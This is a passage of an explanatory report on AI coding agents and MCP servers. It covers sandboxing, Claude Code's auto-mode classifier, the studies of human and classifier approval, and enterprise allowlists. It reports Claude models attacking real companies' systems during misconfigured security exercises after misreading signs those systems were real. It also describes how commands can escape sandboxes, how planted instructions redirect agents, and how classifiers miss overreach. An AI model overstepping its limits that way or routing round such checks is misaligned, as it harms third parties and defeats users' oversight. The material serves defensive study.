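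All of this assumes that the service checks its accounts correctly. In 2025 the work-management company Asana had a fault in that check. Lyons reported in The Register that Asana launched its MCP server on 1 May. On 4 June, according to UpGuard (2025), Asana found a bug that could have shown users data from other organisations, and took the server offline to investigate. Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025) reported that the company told customers on 16 June and that the server was back online on 17 June.

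The bug may therefore have been live for up to five weeks. Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025) cites Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected. The exposed information could include task details, comments and uploaded files. Asana found the bug itself, and the exposure didn't result from an outside attack. When Mashable reported on it, nobody knew whether a serious leak had occurred.

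SANS's *NewsBites* attributes the exposure to incomplete enforcement of access controls. A user could reach the types of data she had permission to see, but from other customers as well as her own company. No approval prompt could have caught this. If an employee asked her assistant to find overdue tasks, she would have had every reason to approve the call, because the request was harmless and her token was valid and had the correct permissions. The other customers' data appeared only in the response. Those customers would have seen no prompt, because their own assistants had made no call.

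Only Asana could stop the exposure for everyone, and it did so by switching the server off. The bug affected data belonging to organisations that used the MCP server, so customers could have reduced their own risk by not connecting to the five-week-old service. Afterwards, Asana asked customers to review their logs for MCP access, check what their AI tools had generated, and report any information that belonged to another company.

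## Local files and processes: what the machine itself allows

On a laptop, the operating system controls which files a program can open, mainly based on the account the program runs under. A local MCP server runs under the user's account. There is no central service between an assistant and those files that could be switched off for everyone, as Asana could do with its server when its check on accounts failed.

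### A one-tool server with the user's full access

The developer wants her assistant to answer questions about a project, so she adds a local server with a single tool, which takes the path of a file in the project folder and returns the file's text. Approving the server seems like a small decision because her application shows one tool with a harmless description.

But she has approved a program, and Anthropic says local servers that Claude Code starts "run with your full access". This server can read the keys she uses to sign in to other machines and change files in her other projects, even in a session where the model never calls its tool.

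This matters even when the server isn't malicious, because the model may request the wrong file, or the server's author may have overlooked a link inside the project folder that leads elsewhere on the disk.

### Three ways to keep it in the project folder

The weakest limit is a list of the folders the server should work in, which MCP calls roots. Claude Code's list contains the folder where the session started and any folders the user has added since. Anthropic recommends this list for a server that "limits its own filesystem access", so it works only if the server's code checks each path against the list. The server's author may forget to include that check or deliberately leave it out.

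The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecated roots, but servers can still use them until at least late July 2027. The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest passing folders through the server's configuration, the addresses of the resources the server offers, or a tool's inputs instead. None of these is stricter than roots, because each still relies on the server's code to stay within the named folder. If the folder is set in the configuration, the user can at least read and change the setting. Passing the folder as a tool input may be weaker than using roots, because the model fills in the inputs.

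A second approach has the application check each call before passing it on. The call includes the tool's name and the file path, so a rule or the user can reject a request for her sign-in keys, even if the server would hand them over. But the check ends when the application forwards the call. If the project contains a link to a private folder, a path through that link looks like any other path in the project. If the program opens a file without a call, the application has nothing to check.

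A sandbox has the operating system enforce limits on the running program. If the program tries to open a file outside the permitted folders, it gets an error, whether the attempt came from the model, a mistake in the code or a hostile update. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

The table below compares the three limits for the file-reading server. Its last column assumes a sandbox that lets the program read its own software and the project folder but gives it no network access.

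| What happens | Roots | Check by the application | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model requests a file outside the project | Stops it if the server compares the path with the list | Stops it if a rule or the user rejects the path | Stops it |
| A link in the project leads to a private file | Stops it if the server works out where the link goes | Unlikely to stop it | Stops it |
| The program reads her sign-in keys unprompted | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
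| The program sends project files to an outside address | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| The model requests a file of passwords inside the project | No effect | Stops it if a rule or the user rejects the path | No effect without a rule for that file |

In the last case, the sandbox is less effective than an attentive user because the operating system can't distinguish the reads she wants from the other reads it permits. Confining the server also doesn't stop the application from sending the model's provider the text the server returns.

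### What the current products confine

Few products start with a sandbox as strict as the one in the table, and two of the best-known coding agents don't apply their sandboxes to local servers.

| Design | Status | Default | Does it confine local MCP servers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code's server sandbox | Available on macOS and Linux | Off | Yes, each server whose entry turns it on |
| Codex's sandbox | Available on macOS, Linux and Windows | On | No |
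| Claude Code's sandbox | Available on macOS, Linux and WSL2, the Linux system inside Windows | Off | No |
| Windows agent registry and workspace | Preview | Workspace off until an administrator enables it | Yes, servers in the registry |
| Microsoft Execution Containers | Generally available since October 2026 | Set by the agent's developer or an administrator | Yes, if they include the server |

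#### VS Code

Of the three coding products, only VS Code lets a user sandbox a particular server from that server's entry. There, the user turns on the sandbox and lists the folders the server may write to and the domains it may contact. The user can also add rules at the top of the file that deny certain paths or domains to every sandboxed server. VS Code ignores permissions placed at the top, so one careless line can't loosen the restrictions on all the servers.

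The file-reading server doesn't need to write to any folder or connect to any domain, so she can leave both of those lists empty. It should then be unable to change her files or send them anywhere. Reading is harder to restrict because the settings only let her list the paths the server may not read. She has to list the folder with her sign-in keys and each of her other private folders, and any she forgets presumably stay readable.

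Turning on the sandbox in VS Code also turns off the approval prompts for that server's tools, on the grounds that the server now runs in a controlled environment. This is reasonable for a file reader with no network access, which can do little harm, but much less so for a local server that manages issues through the tracker's web interface. The user must list the tracker's domain for that server to work, and the sandbox then lets through a request to delete an issue like any other. Without the sandbox, she might have seen a prompt first.

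So for a server that acts on an outside service, she could have less control over what matters most to her. The sandbox setting can also be in .vscode/mcp.json, which teams share, so a colleague who commits the file can accept this trade-off for everyone. Separate settings for the sandbox and the prompts would be better.

#### Codex

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls for its coding agent, Codex. The sandbox mode sets what commands can do, and the approval policy sets when Codex has to ask. By default in mid-2026, the sandbox was on, blocked network access, and limited writing to the active project and temporary folders. Codex could edit files and run commands within those limits without asking, but had to ask before going beyond them. For folders without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo, Codex recommended a read-only mode.

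Because the settings are independent, a user can switch off the prompts and keep the limits. For example, an overnight job can run in read-only mode with a policy of never asking, so nobody has to be there to answer, and the job's commands still can't change any files. Another mode, which OpenAI labels dangerous, removes the sandbox entirely.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that programs started by a command, such as a test runner or a package manager, inherit the command's limits. MCP servers don't inherit these limits. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which covers a newer format for the limits that was in beta in July, lists MCP servers among the things that "use their own controls". So if the developer connects her file-reading server to Codex, the default sandbox confines the commands Codex runs but not the server.

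Codex always requires approval for an MCP call if the server has labelled the tool as destructive, even if the server has also labelled it read-only. This is the safer way to handle contradictory labels, but it still relies on labels the server provides.

#### Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on, and it covers only shell commands. By default, a sandboxed command can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user adds rules against it. It starts with no network access, and Claude Code normally asks the user the first time a command needs a new domain.

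The sandbox doesn't cover Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files, which follow Claude Code's permission rules instead. It also doesn't cover local MCP servers, so it stops a shell command that tries to upload the project to an unknown address, but not the file-reading server if it tries the same thing.

Because of this gap, sandboxed commands can't write to .mcp.json or to Claude Code's settings files, even inside the working folder. A command that could edit them could add a server, which Claude Code would later start outside the sandbox. Codex also makes its own settings folder read-only.

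Users who want to confine servers too have two options. The first, which Anthropic recommends, is to run all of Claude Code inside a container or inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, an open-source program that applies the same limits to any process. This puts the application, its tools and its servers behind one boundary. The second is to wrap a single server by putting the runtime before the command that starts it, as Anthropic showed in an earlier version of its guide. A server's entry is that start command, so the developer could include the wrapper in the entry. The wrapper should then work in any application that reads the entry, provided the runtime supports the machine.

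Claude Code has two modes for sandboxed commands. In one, they run without approval, apart from exceptions such as deleting critical folders. In the other, the usual prompts remain. In the first mode, a user who otherwise approves every edit by hand gets a prompt when the model changes a file with the editing tool, but not when it makes the same change with a sandboxed shell command.

The products also differ when the sandbox can't start. By default, Claude Code runs commands without it, for example when a Linux machine lacks a required package. A setting makes the program exit instead. On macOS, Codex won't run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen limits. That is the better default for anyone who relies on the sandbox instead of approval prompts, though running commands without the sandbox is more convenient and suits people who treat it as an extra.

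Anthropic uses a stronger barrier in Cowork. It runs in a full virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), according to the company overview that Willison quotes in *How we contain Claude across products*.

### Windows: a separate account for the agent

A sandbox removes some of the access a program gets by running as the user. Microsoft is also trying the opposite approach, giving the agent its own account that starts with little access.

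Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an agent workspace, a separate Windows session in which each agent works under its own account while the user keeps working in their own session. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and this enables it for everyone who uses the machine. Microsoft described it as an experimental preview in December 2025.

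An agent's account has limited access to the user's personal folders. It can request access to six: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the preview builds of that month, the user could choose for each agent whether Windows always allows this access, asks every time or never allows it. The agent can also open anything that all users of the machine can open and, by default, use any application installed for all users.

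Windows lists MCP servers in its On-device Agent Registry, where agents can find them. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced the registry as a public preview, along with ready-made servers for File Explorer and system settings. According to Microsoft's prerelease documentation, Windows runs registered servers in a separate environment by default, where they can reach only approved resources. Local servers usually have access to everything unless someone restricts them.

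In the registry and the workspace, the developer's server couldn't simply open the folder with her sign-in keys. But the six folders don't suit a tool that needs only one project. If she keeps the project in Documents, the permission that lets the server read it also lets the server write to it, and covers her letters and tax returns too. If she keeps it outside the six folders, as many programmers do, she has to share its folder separately.

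Microsoft Execution Containers allow finer limits. A developer or an administrator lists the files and network destinations that a single tool, a plugin or the entire agent needs, and Windows enforces the list. Microsoft previewed the containers in June 2026, in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), as a way for agents to work without "the full authority of the user's session", and made them generally available in October.

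*Microsoft Execution Containers* (Microsoft, 2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent can read and change the site's code. It can also read the live server's configuration to see how the site runs, but it can't change that configuration, even if the model identifies this as the quickest way to finish. The agent doesn't control the policy that sets these limits, so it can't grant itself more access.

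A policy like this could limit the file-reading server to reading one folder, as the developer wanted. But the containers are a toolkit for developers and administrators, so she can't count on them unless her agent's maker has adopted them or her company applies them. On 9 October, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft planned to let companies manage the containers "soon" through Intune, its device-management service.

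### What has to be let through

A tool that reads one folder and needs no network access is the easiest kind to confine. Much of what coding agents do is harder to confine, such as installing packages, calling web services and starting local copies of websites to look at the result. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* warns that network restrictions can break all of these. In the Copilot app, the settings for internet and local network access are both on by default. Outbound access is also on by default in the Copilot sandbox, according to VS Code's documentation.

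A sandbox is much less useful for keeping secrets when the network is open. The operating system may still stop a command from damaging files, but the command can send out anything it can read. The sandboxes in Codex and Copilot therefore give different protection by default, because Codex starts with the network closed and Copilot starts with it open.

Closing the network and adding exceptions doesn't work for every tool. Claude Code sends a sandboxed command's traffic through a proxy, a relay on the same machine that checks which host the command is trying to reach. Some tools don't use the proxy, including plain ssh, which programmers use to work on other machines, and most database software, so they can't connect even to a host the user has allowed. Docker, which runs software in containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox at all, according to Anthropic's earlier guide.

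The user can exempt commands for such tools from the sandbox, and they then run with her full access. Anthropic warns against broad exemptions because an exempt tool may take its instructions from a project file, which the model can edit inside the sandbox before running the tool outside it. If a tool needs only one more folder or host, allowing access to that is safer than exempting the tool.

Exceptions can also arise unplanned. When a command fails in the sandbox, the model may request to run it again outside. A user who approves each action by hand normally gets a prompt. But if she has a rule that always allows the command, the rule also covers the second attempt, and the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. She may have written the rule to avoid approving the command each time, before she started using the sandbox. A strict setting prevents these second attempts.

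An allowed host may still be unsafe. A command allowed to download code from GitHub may also be able to upload data there, and Anthropic names github.com as a domain broad enough to let data leak out. OpenAI also notes that its domain rules don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy.

One remedy is to let a command use a credential without holding it. In Claude Code, the user can have the sandbox give commands a placeholder instead of a real access key. The proxy then inserts the real key into requests to the hosts she has chosen. As Anthropic puts it in the overview that Willison quotes, "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated". The command can still misuse the key at those hosts, for example to delete something, but it can't send the key elsewhere. Setup takes some work because the feature relies on an experimental setting that lets the proxy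 read encrypted traffic. On macOS, the feature doesn't work for keys stored in files, and Claude Code blocks access to them instead.

Narrow tools are the easiest to confine. Unfortunately, local servers often run unconfined, even though many of them are narrow. A server that operates a web browser is harder to confine because it may need access to most of the internet to be useful. Limiting its access to files is still worthwhile, but doesn't control what it does on the websites it visits.

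### Test machines that were online by mistake

Telling an agent what it can reach doesn't set any of these limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents from the company's own testing in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises, all built by the same outside partner. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected.

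In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target and the exercise network could reach it. The open connection made the attack possible, and the model also took the connection as a sign that the attack was allowed.

Anthropic blames both the configuration and the models. It found that the models had acted recklessly and misread evidence that the systems were real, and it argues that a model should behave well even when other safeguards fail. It also believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the machines had been isolated as intended. Such incidents appear to be rare, since a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

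On a laptop, too, telling an assistant to read only this project doesn't block its access to other folders. The user has to test what is blocked. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run a few harmless commands that the sandbox should block, such as creating an empty file in the home folder. Typing the commands into Claude Code herself usually doesn't test the sandbox, because those commands run outside it. In a Copilot session, the command "/sandbox policy" shows the restrictions in force.

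Neither check covers the file-reading server. The developer can request a harmless file outside the project folder, and if the server returns the text, she knows that nothing is confining it to that folder. An error is harder to interpret because it may come from the operating system or from the server's own code. If it comes from the server's code, the operating system may still let the process open the file. To tell which, she has to check whether the command her application uses to start the server, or its settings, puts the process in a sandbox.

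## Claude Code's auto mode: approval moves from a person to a classifier

A sandbox can't determine which permitted actions the user wants, so a person or a model still has to judge each one. In Claude Code, the user normally did this until 2026, when Anthropic began giving the job to a classifier, a language model that reviews each proposed action and allows or blocks it.

### From prompts to auto mode in five months

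Claude Code used to ask the user before every file edit and shell command, so users couldn't leave it to work through a long task unattended. Some switched to bypass mode, which runs almost everything without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presents auto mode as a middle path between the two. Auto mode was released on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan and became generally available on 10 July.

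Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on several paid plans, including Pro, Max and Team, would start in auto mode from 14 August. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions have started in auto mode on every plan, as Soldani confirms. On 22 October Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, though the evidence it published in August covers only Claude Code.

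Scripted runs, by contrast, have started in Manual mode, which prompts for approval, since version 2.1.302. Because nobody is there to answer, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the script's author has added a rule or a program to approve it.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic documents a fixed order, which in outline is as follows.

1. Claude Code applies the user's and the administrator's rules. A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule produces a prompt, and an allow rule lets the call through, with some exceptions.
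2. It allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the working folder. It makes exceptions for protected files such as .mcp.json, and it asks the user about the first read outside the working folders.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and calls to outside tools.
4. If the classifier blocks a call, Claude Code gives the model the reason. The model then tries another approach or asks the user.
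5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

If the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

When the developer's assistant posts its log summary to the tracker, the call goes to the classifier, including the text of the post, unless she has a rule for that tool. The classifier's default rules block sending sensitive details to outside recipients without the user's authorisation, so it should block the post if the summary contains a customer's address.

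However, the classifier's input may not show that customers can read the project. When Claude Code itself sends the request for review, it includes the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the model's tool calls, but leaves out the tools' results and the model's explanations. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it leaves these out because results can contain planted instructions and a model can write a persuasive justification for a bad action. A separate check scans the results for planted text before the model reads them.

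In auto mode, a user's instructions can also cause the classifier to block an action. If the developer tells the assistant not to post until she has read the summary, the classifier should block a post even where its default rules would allow it. In Manual mode, such an instruction only makes the model more likely to wait. The classifier may stop enforcing the instruction if her message is lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

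### Broad allow rules and what people can still fix

Many users had already turned off most approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that 49.5% of active terminal users had written at least one rule to allow shell commands. The figures include 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, such as allowing every command that starts with "python". That rule approves almost anything, because the model can write a Python program to do almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that "a sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users also allowed every command starting with "python".

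Claude Code applies permission rules before the classifier, so a very broad allow rule would let the most powerful commands run without the classifier checking them. Claude Code therefore suspends very broad rules while auto mode is on and restores them when the user leaves it. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a project's tests to run, stay in effect. A developer with a blanket Python rule gets more checking in auto mode than in Manual mode, where her rule lets every Python command run unreviewed. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

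Users can switch modes during a session, set a different default, and write ask rules that produce a prompt even in auto mode. An administrator can use managed settings to set the default for everyone or to turn off auto mode, bypass mode, or both.

A developer who has chosen Manual as the default in her home folder could apparently still end up in auto mode if she opens a project whose settings file requests it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores the project's request but then uses the built-in default instead of the user's own. The built-in default is now auto mode. Choosing the mode when she starts the program avoids this, as does a default in managed settings.

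### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic's case for the change starts with approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after answering too many. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts reflexively.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, and Trębacz and colleagues count this as a sign that it works well. How often a reviewer stops dangerous commands is a better measure.

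To compare human approval with auto mode, Anthropic had an outside research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic had auto mode judge the same commands.

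Of the 1,053 commands, people stopped 143 (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 and people alone stopped 6, so both stopped the same 137 and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

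If every command had needed approval from both a person and the classifier, the number stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943. People refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least when the classifier wrongly allowed a command.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue would produce this drop, but so could differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

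The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, but the study probably understates how well people protect their own work, because testers in somebody else's practice project have no database to lose. Knowing about the evaluation may have made some of them more careful, which would have the opposite effect. Anthropic also commissioned the study, sells the product, and doesn't list the commands in its article. The 89% doesn't measure how auto mode handles harmless actions, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. But in Anthropic's March tests, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the result.

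People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the 18 actions, all described in plain language, went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who approved each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

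Yan's study isn't directly comparable with the coding study, because choosing a lounge pass is a matter of taste, unlike destroying a database. Still, Yan's participants answered 18 prompts in a little over two minutes, could understand all of them, and had reason to refuse more than a third, while a developer may see hundreds of prompts, nearly all harmless and many hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and also found problems with user review, which contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files.

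Yan also tested a mixed design, in which a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The model referred all seven unwanted actions, but participants approved 46% of them. Claude Code's classifier avoids this by blocking a risky action instead of asking the user about it. But after three blocks in a row, the decision goes back to the user, who has probably not been following closely.

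Developers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secrets. It found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code. It was higher among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). Heavy users may hear about more incidents, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, though few people would exaggerate their own carelessness.

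*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that asking for approval more often can even be less safe than asking less often. The simulation shows only that this effect is possible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against assuming that people who repeatedly approve requests want the system to approve on their behalf. They may approve because they are tired or have a deadline.

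### Harm in real sessions, and the classifier's misses

The tester study measures clicks on a staged command. To measure actual harm, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

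These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how often each kind of session gets flagged, and if its systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as the others, auto mode would have the higher rate of detected harm overall. Auto mode was also still optional, so the people who chose it may have been more experienced or had safer tasks. A model's grading can be wrong too, particularly about what a user meant. The comparison is therefore consistent with Anthropic's claim but is only weak evidence for it.

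The classifier's error rates depend heavily on the test. In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Because there were so few real actions, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier with synthetic attacks. In those tests, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

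In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier identified a dangerous action but treated something the user had said as consent to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic called auto mode an improvement for people who skip all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. Five months later it made auto mode the default for both groups, saying that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Those tests compared the classifier with typical users rather than careful ones. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

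Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval prompts but points to the 11% of dangerous commands it let through. He worries more about planted instructions than accidents. An outside package could present a malicious program as a routine part of its test setup, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise it. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

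His doubts concern a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts to redirect each agent with planted text. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But this result is mostly evidence about the models rather than the classifier, because fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even in bypass mode, which has no classifier.

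### Codex's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. It made a much larger difference than auto mode did in the Trajectory Labs test, cutting successful attacks on an OpenAI model from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. Codex still did worse than Claude Code overall, though OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

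Auto-review has a narrower job than Anthropic's classifier. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the feature leaves Codex's sandbox and approval policy unchanged. The only change is that a second agent, instead of the user, answers requests to go beyond the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three.

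OpenAI's reviewer also caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task. Anthropic's March figure implies a catch rate of 83%, but on real cases, so the two results don't show which checker is better. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In their own tests, people and programs misled it into approving commands it should have refused, and it never reviews what an agent does inside the sandbox.

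The order of the two controls matters more than a few percentage points of accuracy. In Codex, most commands run within limits that apply regardless of the reviewer's decision. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so much more depends on the classifier's judgement. Using the sandbox with auto mode brings Claude Code closer to the Codex arrangement.

### When the request doesn't say what is allowed

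The worst results come from tasks in which the user's goal is clear but its limits are not. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of auto mode on 128 such tasks, including cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the intended scope, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which Claude Code allows without running the classifier. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks.

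In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to compare Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Their checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively, but also blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of in-scope actions, so they barely distinguished between the two. Claude Code's checker was also inconsistent. Given the same 24 actions three times, it wrongly approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

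In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request doesn't mention this. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules like this one, which appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools returned. It seems harsh to call these failures of the checker, since a careful colleague could have made the same mistake or would have asked.

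Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated its limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

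Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code approved only one of the 24 out-of-scope actions, but this was because the model refused to answer the more detailed review requests and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked many more permitted actions.

Some errors remained even when the limits were clear. Codex's reviewer sometimes identified an action as unauthorised by the user but approved it anyway because the likely damage was small. Other errors came from missing information. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and a checker that doesn't receive the tools' results can't determine whose job it is.

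When the added sentence stated the limits, none of the three agents even proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Claude Code finished 94% of the tasks correctly, up from 25%, and Codex 99%, up from 34%. However, the researchers took the sentences from the answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits and get others wrong. The study also had no human reviewers. The person who made the request would know whose files she meant, but she would have to read the approval prompt to notice a mistake.

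### Stopping an action and choosing the task

At an approval prompt, a person decides both whether a particular command is too dangerous to run and whether the agent is doing what the user wants. There is fairly good evidence for letting a classifier make the first decision, but much less for letting it make the second, which people seem to pay more attention to.

According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users are clearly reading the plans, though some rejections are probably requests for a small change, since users ask for one by choosing "keep planning". A plan is also easier to assess than a command because it comes once, in ordinary language, before anything has happened.

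Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to attribute each decision in about 400,000 sessions to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky command. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

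Auto mode still leaves the plan to the user, but it gives them fewer chances to correct the agent later. Anthropic says auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks questions when the user's request relies on its doing so. Yet 57% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, the situation in which the checkers did worst. Blocking dangerous commands doesn't require discouraging questions about the task, so Anthropic could offer the two as separate settings.

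The first option for approving a plan also starts the work in auto mode. The user may not examine the task again until it is finished, so this is the time to decide whose files the agent may delete or which project it may post to. If she writes those limits in her own message, both the model and the classifier receive them.

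## Company policy: allowlists, gateways and records of what agents did

Limits that a user writes into a request apply only to that task, and she may forget to write them. Her employer may want some limits to apply to every employee's tasks. By default, anyone who runs Claude Code can connect any MCP server. Anthropic reviews connectors before listing them in its directory, but it doesn't audit the security of any server. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot therefore accept managed settings, which an administrator imposes and users can't override.

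### Fixing which servers may load

An administrator can control Claude Code's servers in three ways, which also work together.

| Setting | Effect | Can users add their own servers? |
|---|---|---|
| managed-mcp.json | Claude Code loads only the servers in this file | No |
| managedMcpServers | Every user gets these remote servers | Yes |
| allowedMcpServers and deniedMcpServers | Claude Code checks other servers against these lists before loading them | Yes, if the server passes |

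The managed-mcp.json file is the strictest control. The administrator puts it on each machine, usually with the software the company uses to configure its laptops. Claude Code then ignores servers from projects, plugins and the user's own settings. A file with an empty list turns off nearly all servers. The file doesn't affect the connectors that Claude's desktop app supplies to its own sessions, so the administrator has to restrict those in the organisation's Claude account.

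Allowlists are easier to misconfigure because Claude Code normally merges the company's allowlist with the user's, which lets a user approve a server that the company left out. To prevent this, the administrator must turn on a second setting, allowManagedMcpServersOnly. Denylists always merge, and a denial overrides any approval, so a user can always block a server that the company allows.

An allowlist entry can identify a server by its name, its web address or the command that starts it. If the company approves the issue tracker by the name "tracker", a user can give that name to any other server. Anthropic and GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) both warn that names are not a security control. Addresses and commands are better, but commands can still leave gaps. Claude Code compares the command and its arguments exactly but doesn't compare the environment variables,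 some of which change the code a program loads when it starts. The sample allowlist in GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* approves a browser server at its "latest" version, so it also approves releases that nobody at the company has seen.

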